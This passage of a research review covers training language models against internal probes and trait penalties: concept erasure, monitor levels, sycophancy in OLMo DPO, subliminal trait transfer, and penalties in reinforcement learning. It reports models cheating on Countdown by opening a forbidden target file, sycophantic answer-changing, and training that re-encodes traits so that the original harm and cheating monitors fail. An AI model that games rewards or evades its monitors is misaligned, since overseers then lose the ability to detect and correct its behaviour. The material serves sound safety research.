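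Researchers in other areas also refit, for the same reason. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) trains networks to encode data for transmission without revealing a private attribute. It warns that if the projection stays fixed, the network can learn to encode the private information in a form the projection doesn't remove. Its method therefore refits the projection every five passes through the data. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) trains language models so that a probe can't tell memorised text from other text by its activations. On a model with 70 million parameters, it refits the penalised direction every 25 steps. Its mathematical guarantee covers only that direction, so a probe that uses another direction may still succeed.

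### A nonlinear code in the bird classifier

The small network was built to make the effect easy to study, but Fel and colleagues also saw signs of it in DINOv2. They used the erasure method from *LEACE* (2023), which makes the smallest change to the activations that brings their covariance with a concept to zero. After this change, no linear probe fitted to the same data can do better than a constant guess.

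They applied LEACE at the ninth block while training the whole classifier. On test images, the original direction had an AUROC of 0.44 for detecting the background, and a refitted linear probe reached only 0.59. A nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. LEACE made the average activations for land and water backgrounds equal, but the way the activations' entries varied together still depended on the background. Two layers later, linear probes could detect the background again.

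This shows that the information survived in the covariances, but not that DINOv2 used the same product code as the small network. When Fel and colleagues instead used different penalties at the same block to reduce reliance on the background without deleting it, the original direction kept an AUROC of 0.98 to 1.0, and worst-group accuracy reached between 85.9% and 93.8%. The background could stay where it was because these penalties only discouraged predictions from depending on it.

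*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) tested several methods that also erase covariance information, with the aim of making features harder for a network to learn. All of them backfired to some degree, and the paper advises caution in using them. LEACE, which leaves the covariances alone, reliably made features harder to learn.

### Five levels of monitoring

Fel and colleagues propose five tests of a trained model, called "level 1" to "level 5". Each test uses a monitor that keeps less of the original than the one before.

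| Level | What stays the same | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Original probe | Everything | A concept still encoded along the old direction |
| 2. Linear refit | Linear probe, layer and model | Re-encoding along a new direction |
| 3. Nonlinear refit | Layer and model | A nonlinear code |
| 4. Different layer | Model | A concept that is readable elsewhere, including a code that a later layer has decoded |
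| 5. Different model | Nothing | A concept visible in the model's input or output |

To check whether the existing monitor still works, a developer can run labelled examples through the trained model and see whether the original probe still separates them. A low average score on the model's own new answers does not show that the monitor works, because circumvention can also produce one. If the probe fails on the labelled examples, the trait may have moved, disappeared or become nonlinear.

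If a refitted linear probe then detects the trait, the model still represents it linearly. The developer can monitor the trait with the new probe but can no longer rely on the old one. If the refitted probe fails, the trait may have been erased or may be encoded nonlinearly.

If a refitted nonlinear probe can detect the trait, the layer contains information about it. This is weak evidence that the model uses that information, because a nonlinear probe could read a feature even in an untrained network. If the probe fails, the trait may still be present, because a different kind of nonlinear probe might still detect it. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues stopped particular nonlinear classifiers from predicting a concept, but the protection did not carry over to different ones. *MANCE* (2026), another erasure method, fits a new nonlinear probe after each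 round of editing, since removing the most easily detected signal can expose others.

A probe at a different layer can find information that the penalised layer seems to have lost. In the LEACE experiment, a linear probe two layers later recovered it. Such a result shows that the model still represents the concept, but not that its behaviour depends on it. If a probe fails at one other layer, probes at the remaining layers may still succeed.

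The last test usually involves giving the text to a separate language model. That model sees only text, so re-encoding can't affect its judgment, but it also misses any trait that the trained model represents without expressing.

Erasure is the hardest outcome to confirm, because the evidence for it consists of failed attempts to find the trait. In the bird classifier, the accuracy of the linear and nonlinear probes fell together, as we would expect from erasure. But it stayed well above chance, so some information about the background remained readable.

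### A direction can rotate while its monitor still works

Researchers sometimes measure the angle between a trait's direction before and after training. A large angle shows that the representation has changed, but the old monitor may still work. Suppose honest answers stay at (0, 0) while training moves sycophantic answers from (3, 0) to (3, 4). The normalized difference of means rotates about 53 degrees, from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8). The old monitor, which uses only the first coordinate, still scores sycophantic answers 3 and honest ones 0.

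A monitor can still detect a trait if activations with and without the trait stay far enough apart along the monitor's direction, even if they move a long way along other directions. In one of Fel and colleagues' language-model runs, the harmfulness direction rotated by about 50 degrees during training, but the original probe's AUROC fell only from 0.87 to 0.84.

A monitor can also fail when the difference of means has not rotated. If activations start to vary more along that direction for unrelated reasons, the scores of sycophantic and honest answers overlap more and the AUROC falls. The angle between the old and new directions is useful for studying how training changes a representation, but only a test on labelled examples shows whether the monitor can still detect the trait.

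### Why behaviour needs its own test

Probe results can mislead in both directions. In the small network with frequent refits, the linear probe detected almost nothing, although the network used the unwanted feature almost as well as before. In the bird classifier trained with the penalty on the slope, the original probe detected the background almost perfectly, although the rise in worst-group accuracy to at least 93% showed that the classifier had largely stopped relying on it.

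Fel and colleagues tested whether the small network still used the feature by comparing its accuracy after a new projection with the best accuracy possible without the feature. The network scored 0.80, above the limit of 0.652, so it must still have been using the feature. They could calculate that limit because they had generated the data themselves, but nobody can calculate how well a language model should perform without sycophancy.

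The method used for the birds is easier to transfer. Images in which the bird and the background point to different labels show which one the classifier relies on. For a persona trait, the equivalent is a prompt to which the trait and the intended behaviour give different answers, such as one where a user insists on a false claim. If the model gives in, it still has the trait in that situation, whatever its probes read. Even if it doesn't, it may give in in situations the test left out, and a working probe can then add information that the answers don't show.

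### Limits of the three outcomes

Fel and colleagues do not claim their three outcomes are the only ones. The product code combines the unwanted feature with one other quantity at a time. Training might instead combine it with several at once, or spread it over many layers or tokens, and each of these would probably need its own monitor. Their analysis also assumes that gradient descent simply follows the loss, though they note that earlier work has raised the possibility that a model could deliberately delete a representation and relearn it later.

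The effect of scale is also unknown. The largest language model Fel and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters, and Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, puts the tested models at roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems. Fel told Booth that he expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make monitoring easier. But larger models also have more layers and more directions in which training could re-encode a trait. Training time also matters, because nonlinear codes develop slowly and a short experiment could end before one appears. Fel and colleagues leave open whether their mostly favourable monitoring results will hold for frontier models and training runs.

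## Penalising traits and drift during supervised and preference fine-tuning

A language model can become more sycophantic during training even when almost none of its training examples look sycophantic. Fel and colleagues studied such a case in OLMo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data and intermediate versions. This case is a useful test of a trait penalty because the developer cannot fix the problem just by finding and deleting sycophantic examples.

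### How OLMo 3 becomes more sycophantic

The increase happens during preference fine-tuning, which follows supervised fine-tuning. Each training example consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. It measures both changes against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage:

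margin = change in log-probability of the chosen answer − change in log-probability of the rejected answer

loss = −log σ(β × margin)

The function σ (sigma) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β (beta) sets how sharply the loss responds to the margin. In the run that Fel and colleagues describe in most detail, β is 5 and the log-probabilities are averages per token. At the start, the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer's average log-probability rises by 0.1 and the rejected answer's falls by 0.1, the margin is 0.2 and the loss drops to 0.31.

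To measure sycophancy, the researchers ask the model a factual multiple-choice question from MMLU, a standard benchmark. A simulated user then objects to the answer, for instance by telling the model that it is wrong and should admit the mistake. The sycophancy rate is how often the model changes its answer after the objection. Blank and colleagues first reported that this rate rises sharply when OLMo 3 is trained with DPO.

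The preference data doesn't obviously explain the rise in sycophancy. Fel and colleagues used a language model to judge the answers. It labelled fewer than 1% of the examples as sycophantic, and more of these were rejected answers than chosen ones. Going by these labels alone, DPO should have made the model slightly less sycophantic.

The leading explanation is that OLMo picks up general differences between the two models that wrote most of the answers in the data. Qwen3-32B, a strong model, wrote the chosen answers, and Qwen3-0.6B, a much weaker one, wrote the rejected ones. Blank and colleagues found the strong model more than ten times as sycophantic as the weak one. DPO trains on the contrast between chosen and rejected answers, so it could teach OLMo differences that can't be seen in any single pair of answers. This would be a form of subliminal learning, but it remains a hypothesis.

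Fel and colleagues also searched the data with trait directions. They computed difference-of-means directions in several ways and compared them by steering, or adding a direction to the model's activations while it answers. The best direction came from pairs of replies, one in which the model apologises and gives in and one in which it politely holds firm. Steering along it moved the sycophancy rate anywhere between 0% and 90%, while a random direction lowered the rate only to 43%. The direction therefore has a causal effect on sycophancy.

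Even this direction revealed little in the preference data. Its highest-scoring tokens followed much the same pattern as those for a random direction. When another language model described these tokens without being told which direction they came from, its descriptions were mostly about formatting and the boundaries of texts.

### Which methods prevented the increase

An ideal method would keep all the abilities that DPO teaches and leave sycophancy at its earlier level. A developer can always get less sycophancy by lowering the learning rate, but the model then also learns less from the preference data. Fel and colleagues compared several methods against this baseline trade-off on the same 7-billion-parameter model.

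| Method | What it changes in training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Removes pairs that score high on the trait direction | About the same trade-off as a lower learning rate |
| Reward shaping | Adjusts the training signal of individual examples by their trait score | About the same trade-off |
| Inoculation prompting | Adds a prompt that asks for the trait, then drops it after training | About the same trade-off |
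| Preventative steering | Adds the trait direction to the activations | Clearly better than the trade-off |
| Reliance penalty (gradient times input) | Penalises the margin's dependence on the trait direction | Close to the ideal |

Filtering with the best direction had a statistically significant but small effect, even when it removed 30,000 pairs. With the reliance penalty, sycophancy stayed near its level before DPO, while the DPO loss and the average score on six benchmarks were close to those of ordinary DPO. The penalty worked whether the researchers kept the penalised direction fixed or recomputed it during training.

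Fel and colleagues suspect that the weaker methods need the trait to appear somewhere in the examples. Filtering can't remove a pattern that is spread over the whole dataset, and scoring individual answers does little if hardly any are sycophantic. Gradient times input and preventative steering instead change the direction of the gradient. But this explanation doesn't cover all reliance penalties. Two others, one that swaps the trait score between examples and one that adds random noise to it, worked in the bird classifier but failed in this setting.

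The experiment gave similar results on OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 3 32B, and penalty strengths between 0.1 and 1 were enough at every size. The evidence is weakest for the largest model because DPO made it only a little more sycophantic, leaving a smaller increase to prevent and proportionally larger uncertainty.

### Whether OLMo lost the trait or the signal

The sycophancy rate is measured from the model's answers and doesn't use the penalised score, so the fact that it didn't rise is evidence that the penalty prevented the behaviour. To check whether the monitor still worked, Fel and colleagues tested it on labelled replies that had not influenced the training.

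They took conversations in which a user challenges a correct answer and gave each one two endings. In one, the model gives in with a phrase such as "I stand corrected", and in the other it stands by its answer. The test set had 96 such pairs, based on 67 questions. The monitor used the average activation over the words before the answer letter, so it had access to the reply's framing but not the letter.

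The original monitor became somewhat less accurate during training but still worked, with its direction's AUROC falling from 0.981 to 0.931. A refitted linear probe scored perfectly at every step. Early in training, part of the difference between the two kinds of reply became orthogonal to the original direction. That part then stopped growing and stayed smaller than the part along the original direction, so the re-encoding was limited.

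The refitted probe scored perfectly, but all the replies came from five templates for giving in and five for holding firm, so it could have learned to recognise apologetic wording. The score shows that the model still represents the difference between these replies, but not that a probe would catch subtler sycophancy in the model's own writing. The monitoring figures also come from a single training run.

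In another experiment, Fel and colleagues located the change inside the network by replacing some layers of the ordinary DPO model with the same layers from the penalised model. Replacing five consecutive layers that ended at or just after the penalised layer produced up to 76% of the reduction in sycophancy. Replacing a single layer before the penalised one produced at most 20%, and replacing one after it produced none. The average benchmark score never changed by more than 0.6 points.

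So the penalty mostly changed how the model computes the activations that reach the penalised layer, and had little effect on how later layers use them. A reliance penalty allows both kinds of change, but here it changed the model's representation of sycophancy more than how the model uses that representation.

Together, the results show a failure to acquire the trait, with most of the signal intact. They cover only one kind of sycophancy, because both the trait direction and the behavioural test involve a user who disputes a multiple-choice answer. A model that keeps its answer in that situation could still flatter users about their business plans.

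### Traits that travel through number sequences

The source of the trait in the OLMo case is only hypothesised, whereas Liu and colleagues planted the trait in their data themselves. In their experiments on subliminal learning, each student model trained on up to 10,000 number sequences from a teacher model that was either malicious or fond of a particular animal. Their corridor penalty applies when the student's drift leaves a narrow band. They measure drift as a weighted sum of changes in log-probability on a fixed bank of answers.

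To measure malice, each student was asked eight open questions, 20 times each. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, judged the answers, and an answer counted as malicious only if it was both clearly misaligned and reasonably coherent. When the teacher and student were both 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, the student gave malicious answers 29.55% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 6.45% of the time with the corridor penalty. Accuracy on the number task did not change. The 6.45% rate is uncertain because each model gave only 160 answers and the rate had a standard deviation of 5.25 percentage points across three training runs.

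For animals, the researchers used 50 questions with 200 answers each and counted how often the target animal came up. These are the average rates for the Qwen model:

| Animal | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Corridor penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | 1.1% | 30.7% | 1.7% |
| Cat | 1.7% | 6.5% | 1.1% |
| Dog | 10.3% | 28.9% | 13.6% |
| Tiger | 7.9% | 16.1% | 2.2% |
| Whale | 0.6% | 48.1% | 0.3% |

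The penalty lowered the rate for every animal, but for tigers the rate ended well below its starting point even though the measured drift was almost zero. A score inside the band therefore does not mean the behaviour is unchanged.

Llama 3.1 8B gives a weaker test because ordinary fine-tuning substantially transferred only the preference for owls. The penalty reduced the rate of that preference from 17.8% to 0.6%. It also lowered the Llama students' accuracy on the number task by about 4 percentage points in the animal experiments, so it does not always preserve task performance.

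The penalty can handle two traits at once. Liu and colleagues used a teacher that was both malicious and fond of owls, and added together a corridor penalty for each trait. Malicious answers fell from 43.1% to 0%, and mentions of owls from 21.3% to 1.7%. The developer still had to know both traits in advance and build a bank of answers for each.

Targeting the trait also preserved more task accuracy than the standard general restraint, a penalty on KL divergence. KL divergence measures how far the student's output probabilities have moved from the original model's, so the penalty restrains improvement on the number sequences as well as movement towards malice. At its strongest setting, the KL penalty reduced malicious answers to 3.57% but lowered accuracy by 12.3 points. A weaker setting lowered accuracy by 8.8 points and left malicious answers at 9.87%, a higher rate than with the corridor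 penalty.

### Looking for the trait outside the penalised score

A student could satisfy the corridor penalty by changing its probabilities only for the answers in the bank. The behavioural tests are evidence against this because they use freely written answers. Liu and colleagues also built two more owl banks with different questions and system prompts. When they penalised drift on one bank, drift on the other two was 0.36 and 1.12, compared with 8.11 and 6.68 after ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the suppression carried over to the banks without the penalty, but some drift remained.

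Owls were a favourable case. Banks with different wording produced a stable direction for owls, tigers and whales, but they agreed only partly for cats and were unreliable for dogs. A penalty based on one bank can hardly control a trait whose direction depends on the wording. The penalised rate also stayed furthest above its starting point for dogs.

A further control makes it harder to say why the penalty works. Liu and colleagues built a bank from the same prompts but shuffled the animal labels, so its direction no longer pointed towards owls. They also tried a random direction perpendicular to the owl direction.

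| Training | Drift on the owl bank | Mentions of owls |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 8.32 | 15.4% |
| Penalty on the owl direction | 0.01 | 2.0% |
| Penalty on the shuffled direction | 1.91 | 2.6% |
| Penalty on the right-angled direction | 3.85 | 13.0% |

The shuffled direction suppressed the behaviour almost as well as the correct one, even though much more drift remained on the owl bank. Penalising an arbitrary direction was not enough, as the last row shows. The shuffled direction may have worked because its score still depends on the probabilities of animal names, so holding it steady also limits new preferences for animals. In that case the penalty would work partly by restraining the whole topic, and the drop in owl mentions would not be evidence that the researchers had found the trait's own direction.

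A model's drift score can also be high when it rarely shows the trait. Llama students drifted by 1.24 with a malicious Qwen teacher and 1.32 with a malicious Gemma teacher, compared with 0.89 with a Llama teacher, but all of them gave malicious answers less than 1% of the time. A developer who penalised this drift would have had almost no malicious behaviour to remove.

In the experiments, the Qwen students lost the trait in their freely written answers, including answers to questions that had not been penalised. The experiments do not show whether the activations changed, so a student could still represent the teacher's preference internally without expressing it.

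### When suppressed misalignment comes back

Longer training can undo a result of this kind. The clearest case is *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026), which tries to prevent narrow fine-tuning from making a model broadly misaligned. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,900 examples of bad advice in one field, such as finance or law. They wanted the model to learn the bad advice so that they could test whether a penalty stops it from spreading to other subjects. This is harder than an ordinary safety problem, in which the task and the model's good behaviour seldom conflict.

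Their penalty acts on features from a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, drawn from a dictionary of tens of thousands. Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose the features in three steps:

- They ran the original model and a misaligned one on 44 prompts, and picked out the features whose average strength differed most.
- They steered along each of these features. A feature passed if it made the original model misbehave and if steering the opposite way made the misaligned model behave better.
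- They ranked the remaining features by how much they could change behaviour before too many answers became incoherent.

During fine-tuning, the penalty compares the strength of each chosen feature with its strength in a frozen copy of the original model. It grows with the square of any change in the misaligned direction and ignores changes the other way. For example, if a feature linked to misalignment has a strength of 1.0 in the frozen copy, a rise to 1.5 adds 0.25 to the penalty, while a fall to 0.6 adds nothing. Gradients flow through the score to the model being trained.

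The researchers chose the features using finance data and tested the penalty on six fields. At one penalty strength, misaligned answers to unrelated prompts fell by 93% on average. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and the model gave the intended bad advice 4.14% less often, relative to ordinary fine-tuning. The test prompts differed from those used to choose the features. Over runs of this length, the model lost most of its broad misalignment.

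When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for much longer, however, misalignment returned even with the penalty still applied. They looked for its source with activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another to see which layers restore a behaviour. The evidence was consistent with the model using other features or layers to produce the same behaviour. Modified versions of the penalty recovered only part of its original effect.

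This later stage fits the definition of circumvention. The penalty still discouraged the chosen features from growing, so the readings of a monitor that tracked only those features could have looked normal while the model gave misaligned answers. The rerouting is an inference from the patching results, and other changes over a long training run may have contributed. But the return of the behaviour was observed directly, so success in a short run does not establish that a trait has gone permanently.

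The linear analysis by Fel and colleagues may explain why the experiments differ. In this analysis, a blocked concept grows back at a speed that depends on how much it would still lower the task loss. In the OLMo experiment, the penalised model reached about the same DPO loss as the ordinary one, so becoming sycophantic would have lowered the loss little. In the Qwen experiments on number sequences, the students lost almost no accuracy. In *BLOCK-EM*, the model learned its task slightly less well under the penalty, so gradient descent could still lower the task loss by finding a way around the penalty.

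If this explanation is right, a loss of accuracy under a penalty suggests that the penalty's effect may not last. The Llama students that lost about 4 points of accuracy under the corridor penalty would then be the best ones to train for longer to see whether the effect fades. Liu and colleagues did not run this test, and the explanation is untested in large language models.

### Trait scores that move under neutral data

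Fine-tuning can move a model's trait scores even when the data carry no trait, although a drift penalty treats such movement as a sign that the model is acquiring the trait. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on number sequences or on worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The teacher model was instructed to have a favourite animal in some runs but not in others. Throughout training, they measured the probability that the student would begin its answer to questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" with the target animal.

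On average, neutral data hardly changed this probability. It rose by 0.03 percentage points with number sequences and fell by 0.17 with mathematics solutions. But averages can hide shifts in opposite directions, and Yanagisawa and colleagues report unexpected shifts for individual traits under neutral data. The size of these shifts was strongly related to how likely the model was to name the animal initially.

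Arithmetic accounts for part of such a relationship. Models compute probabilities from scores called logits. For a choice between naming an animal and not naming it, the logit is the logarithm of the odds. If fine-tuning happens to raise this logit by 0.5, a probability of 20% becomes about 29%, while a probability of 0.1% becomes about 0.16%. The same increase in the logit therefore looks like a large change of character if the answer was already common, but is barely visible if it was rare.

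Measuring log-probabilities does not solve the problem. In this example, the log-probability of the common answer rises by 0.38 and that of the rare one by 0.50. A metric built from log-probabilities, like the one in the corridor penalty, would therefore shift at least as much for the rare answer, where no user would notice the change, as for the common one.

The timing of checks adds to the uncertainty. Under biased data, the probabilities often jumped and fell back during training, and some eventually moved away from the teacher's preference. A check at the end of a run can therefore miss a trait that was strong halfway through, and a single check in the middle can catch a temporary spike.

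Results also vary widely between runs. In the main experiment by Liu and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning raised mentions of dogs to 28.9%, with a standard deviation of 21.3 points across three runs. In another of their comparisons, with the same model and number of runs, the average was 8.7%, below the original model's 10.3%. Researchers who do only three runs could therefore mistake a chance drop for an effect of the penalty. The results for owls are more reliable, because ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate well above its starting point in each comparison, while the rate with the penalty stayed near 2%.

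### Restraining all change early in training

Yanagisawa and colleagues' method, liminal training, uses a KL penalty instead of trait scores. The penalty stays at full strength for the first of three passes through the data, then declines steadily to zero. It restrains every change in the model's output probabilities on the training examples, so the developer does not need to know which trait the teacher has.

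Ordinary fine-tuning on the mathematics solutions raised the probability of the teacher's animal by an average of 3.32 percentage points, and liminal training raised it by 0.85. The models' average accuracy in mathematics rose by 23.0 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 22.2 with liminal training. Some models differed widely from these averages. In Gemma 3 4B, the animal's probability still rose by 4.14 points with liminal training, compared with 13.32 with ordinary fine-tuning. Llama 3 8B gained 7.3 points less accuracy with liminal training than with ordinary fine-tuning.

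Liminal training also limited a trait that is easy to see, answering in French. When the researchers used it to train a student on solutions written in French, the student still answered English questions in English and gained much of the improvement in mathematics.

The timing of the penalty seems to matter. A KL penalty applied only during the first pass did better than a constant one, and penalties concentrated at the end did worse. This may help explain why the constant KL penalty tested by Liu and colleagues had such large drawbacks. However, Yanagisawa and colleagues measured a trait by its average probability over all of training. An early penalty lowers the measurements from the start, while a late one cannot change those already taken, so early penalties score better on this measure even if the finished models are equally biased.

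Liminal training lowered the trait's measured probability without penalising a trait score, so training put no pressure on the model to evade a monitor. It is a useful comparison for targeted penalties, but it gives no evidence on whether a monitor would keep working if its score were penalised.

A developer who penalises a trait score has to decide how much movement to tolerate. The range that Liu and colleagues chose reflects how uneven the bank of answers is, not how far harmless fine-tuning would move the score. When they trained students on program code written by an owl-loving teacher, ordinary fine-tuning moved the owl score below the tolerated range, and the students mentioned owls less often. The penalty then pushed the score back up, and mentions of owls rose slightly above their original rate. Running the same fine-tuning several times on neutral data would show how much movement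 is normal, and the developer could set the range from that.

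## Using internal scores as penalties in reinforcement learning

The fine-tuning experiments in the previous section trained models on fixed text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so a penalty on a trait score can change what it writes. But the model also tries many answers, so it can find some that keep the trait and avoid the penalty.

Fel and colleagues ran the two experiments that compare the options most closely. They work at Goodfire, which develops training tools based on interpretability, the study of models' internal workings. Goodfire has a commercial interest in favourable results, so tests by other groups matter more than usual. One of the two experiments builds on such a test by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen.

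### A cheat that earns full reward

The first experiment uses Countdown, the number game described earlier. Qwen3.5-9B reads some numbers from a file and submits arithmetic expressions until one of them equals a target. The prompt gives only a range that contains the target. A second file contains the target itself, but the prompt forbids the model to open it. A solution on attempt n earns

reward = 0.8 + 0.2 ÷ n

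and a failure earns nothing. Solving the problem on the first attempt earns 1, and solving it on the fifth earns 0.84, so knowing the target is valuable. The game also has an honest shortcut, because the target is always the lowest number in the range. A model that learns this pattern can earn full reward without cheating.

Within ten updates of ordinary training, the share of attempts that cheated by opening the forbidden file rose from about 0.15 to 1.00, and honest solving fell to zero. Penalising a random direction made no difference. Fel and colleagues also tried discarding the cheating attempts before each update, but this worked in only one of three runs.

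Penalising an internal score for cheating worked much better. The researchers tested detached and attached scores from the model's own activations, as well as a score from a larger frozen model. Every version suppressed file-opening within about ten updates, and honest solving reached 0.96 to 0.98 after 150 updates. These figures are averages over three runs and don't depend on the monitor, because the transcripts record whether the model opened the file.

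Fel and colleagues then gave the models 512 chess puzzles without any further training. Here, too, a forbidden file contained the answer.

| Training on Countdown | Opened the forbidden file | Solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary | 99% | 1% |
| Penalty from the model's own activations | at most 0.4% | 48% to 60% |
| Penalty from a frozen model | at most 0.4% | 71% |

Training on one game changed how the models treated forbidden files in another. But the two games have the same design, so this is little evidence about other kinds of cheating.

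*HACKTRACE* (2026) used a task closer to everyday programming. It trained Qwen3-8B on coding problems, rewarded it for passing the visible tests, and subtracted λ times a monitor's score. With λ at 10, the cheating rate was 0.8% with one monitor and 0.5% with another, but the model passed honestly only 19.9% and 26.2% of the time, respectively, so most attempts neither cheated nor succeeded. The high rate of honest solving in Countdown probably overstates what a penalty can achieve elsewhere, because Countdown has an honest strategy that is easy to learn and gets as much reward as cheating, and many real tasks do not.

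### What the original probe could still detect

To test the monitor after training, Fel and colleagues ran the same transcripts from the original model through each trained model and checked whether the original probe could still distinguish forbidden file calls from permitted ones. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on each kind of call and is 0.5 for guessing.

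The original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 with an attached score, but stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 with the other penalties. A refitted linear probe reached 0.97 to 0.98 on every model, so all of them still represented the difference.

In the attached runs, the cheating stopped, but the original monitor also stopped working. A developer who relied on that monitor would have reached the right conclusion about the trained model by luck, since the monitor could easily have missed the cheating if it had continued. Part of the drop in balanced accuracy may come from a general shift in the probe's scores, which a new threshold could correct. The harmfulness experiment avoids this ambiguity by using AUROC, which measures only how well the probe ranks examples.

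### Training against probes for harm

The second experiment extends work by Libon and colleagues (2026) in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. They used Mistral 7B Instruct, which has no refusal training, and Llama 3 8B after removing its refusal direction with a technique called abliteration. Both models comply with harmful requests.

At each step, the current model wrote answers and a probe scored every token for harm. The loss was the attached penalty described earlier, max(0, 1 + s), where s is the token's score. A KL term also limited changes in the model's behaviour on harmless requests. Separately from the probe, another language model rated the harmfulness of answers to 100 harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1.

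When Libon and colleagues kept the probe fixed, training clearly circumvented it. The penalty fell to zero, but much of the harmful behaviour continued, and the harm score stayed above 0.40 for every model and type of probe. Training had shifted the activations for harmful and harmless answers the same way along the probe's direction, until the probe classified the harmful ones as safe too. The two groups remained separate, so a new probe could still distinguish them.

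In this setting, refitting the probe after every model update reduced harm much more, with little loss of general ability. New linear probes still detected harm with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the two original models.

However, the models rarely learned to refuse. The loss penalized certain activations without specifying what a good answer would be. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses to harmful requests, while a large share of responses was disrupted text, particularly from Mistral. Other responses changed the subject. For example, when a user asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model said that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.

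The change was still hard to undo with abliteration. Abliteration raised the standard Llama model's harm score from 0.09 to 0.76, but it raised the scores of the models trained with refitted probes by at most 0.07. Those models seldom refuse explicitly, so they depend less on the direction that abliteration removes.

Libon and colleagues got cleaner results for honesty. They trained Qwen3-14B against probes for dishonesty and tested it on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, and the answers stayed coherent. New probes detected dishonesty almost perfectly on data like their training examples. On MASK, their AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.72, but it was already low before training, at 0.73.

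### Attached and detached scores on the same task

Fel and colleagues compared the attached probe loss with detached rewards, using the same models and training data. Their main reward came from a difference-of-means direction for harm, which they read in either the current model or a frozen copy.

The table lists Mistral's figures first and Llama's second. For each method, it shows the checkpoint with the lowest harm score among those that kept at least 95% of the model's general ability and answered at least 80% of a set of safe questions.

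| Training | Harm score | Safe questions answered | Original probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70, 0.71 | 98%, 98% | 0.87, 0.87 |
| Attached probe loss, refitted probe | 0.16, 0.19 | 98%, 90% | 0.64, 0.52 |
| Detached reward, frozen copy | 0.01, 0.01 | 80%, 86% | 0.84, 0.85 |

The detached reward reduced harm further and largely preserved the monitor, but it made the models refuse more safe questions. Reading the direction in the current model also left the original probe at 0.84 and 0.85. The probe therefore seems to survive because the score is detached, and a frozen reader isn't essential. All of Fel and colleagues' harmfulness results, including those for long runs, use one seed per setting, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

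The researchers also ran the attached loss at the strength Libon and colleagues used. Within 50 updates, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64, whether they kept the penalised probe fixed or refitted it. A new linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86. Refitting did lower the harm score, which ended at 0.05 to 0.07, compared with 0.53 to 0.62 with a fixed probe. But with the refitted probe, the models answered only 36% to 52% of the safe questions.

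Training on text alone gave a different trade-off. Fel and colleagues had a language model judge the harmfulness of answers and used its judgments for preference training with DPO. After this training on Mistral, the original probe scored 0.86 and the harm score fell to 0.25. But when they forced the model to begin its answer with a compliant phrase, the harm score rose to 0.55. The model trained with the frozen copy had a harm score of only 0.04 under the same test.

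### Why an attached score does more damage

Training can use the gradient of an attached score to compute exactly how to change the activations. Suppose a probe's direction is (0.6, 0.8) and its score s is the projection of an activation onto that direction. A token in a harmful answer with activation (2, 1) scores 2, and a token in a safe answer with activation (1, −2) scores −1. The penalty max(0, 1 + s) is then 3 for the harmful token and 0 for the safe one.

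The slope of the score with respect to the activation is the probe's direction itself. Gradient descent therefore pushes the harmful activation straight back along that direction until the penalty reaches zero:

(2, 1) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.2, −1.4)

Both tokens now score −1, so the probe can't separate them, even though the text may be unchanged. The activations still differ by (−0.8, 0.6), which is perpendicular to the probe's direction, and a refitted probe can use that difference. In a real model the two kinds of activation share weights, so changing one usually changes the other too, but the example shows how the probe's ranking can fail while the activations still contain the information.

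A detached score has no such direct effect, so the activations change only as a side effect of making some answers more likely than others. Fel and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. When they used the same probe as a detached reward, its AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. They also trained models on a frozen copy's score, with and without an attached probe loss. The original probe's AUROC on Mistral was 0.67 with the loss and 0.82 without it, and on Llama it was 0.74 with the loss and 0.84 without it.

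Moving the monitor to another layer may not avoid the damage. The attached loss acted at layer 19, but its gradient passed through all earlier layers, and the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards.

Longer training made the problem worse. After 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, so it usually gave safe answers higher harm scores than harmful ones. Refitted linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87 across the layers. Nonlinear probes improved on them by only 0.02 to 0.04, about as much as in a model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the harm information moved to new linear directions rather than into a nonlinear code.

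Training also allowed some tokens to avoid the penalty. Fel and colleagues had excluded any token whose activation was more than twice the original model's median length. The attached loss made activations longer, and some eventually passed this limit. Those tokens no longer counted towards the loss, so the loss could be low because they had been excluded.

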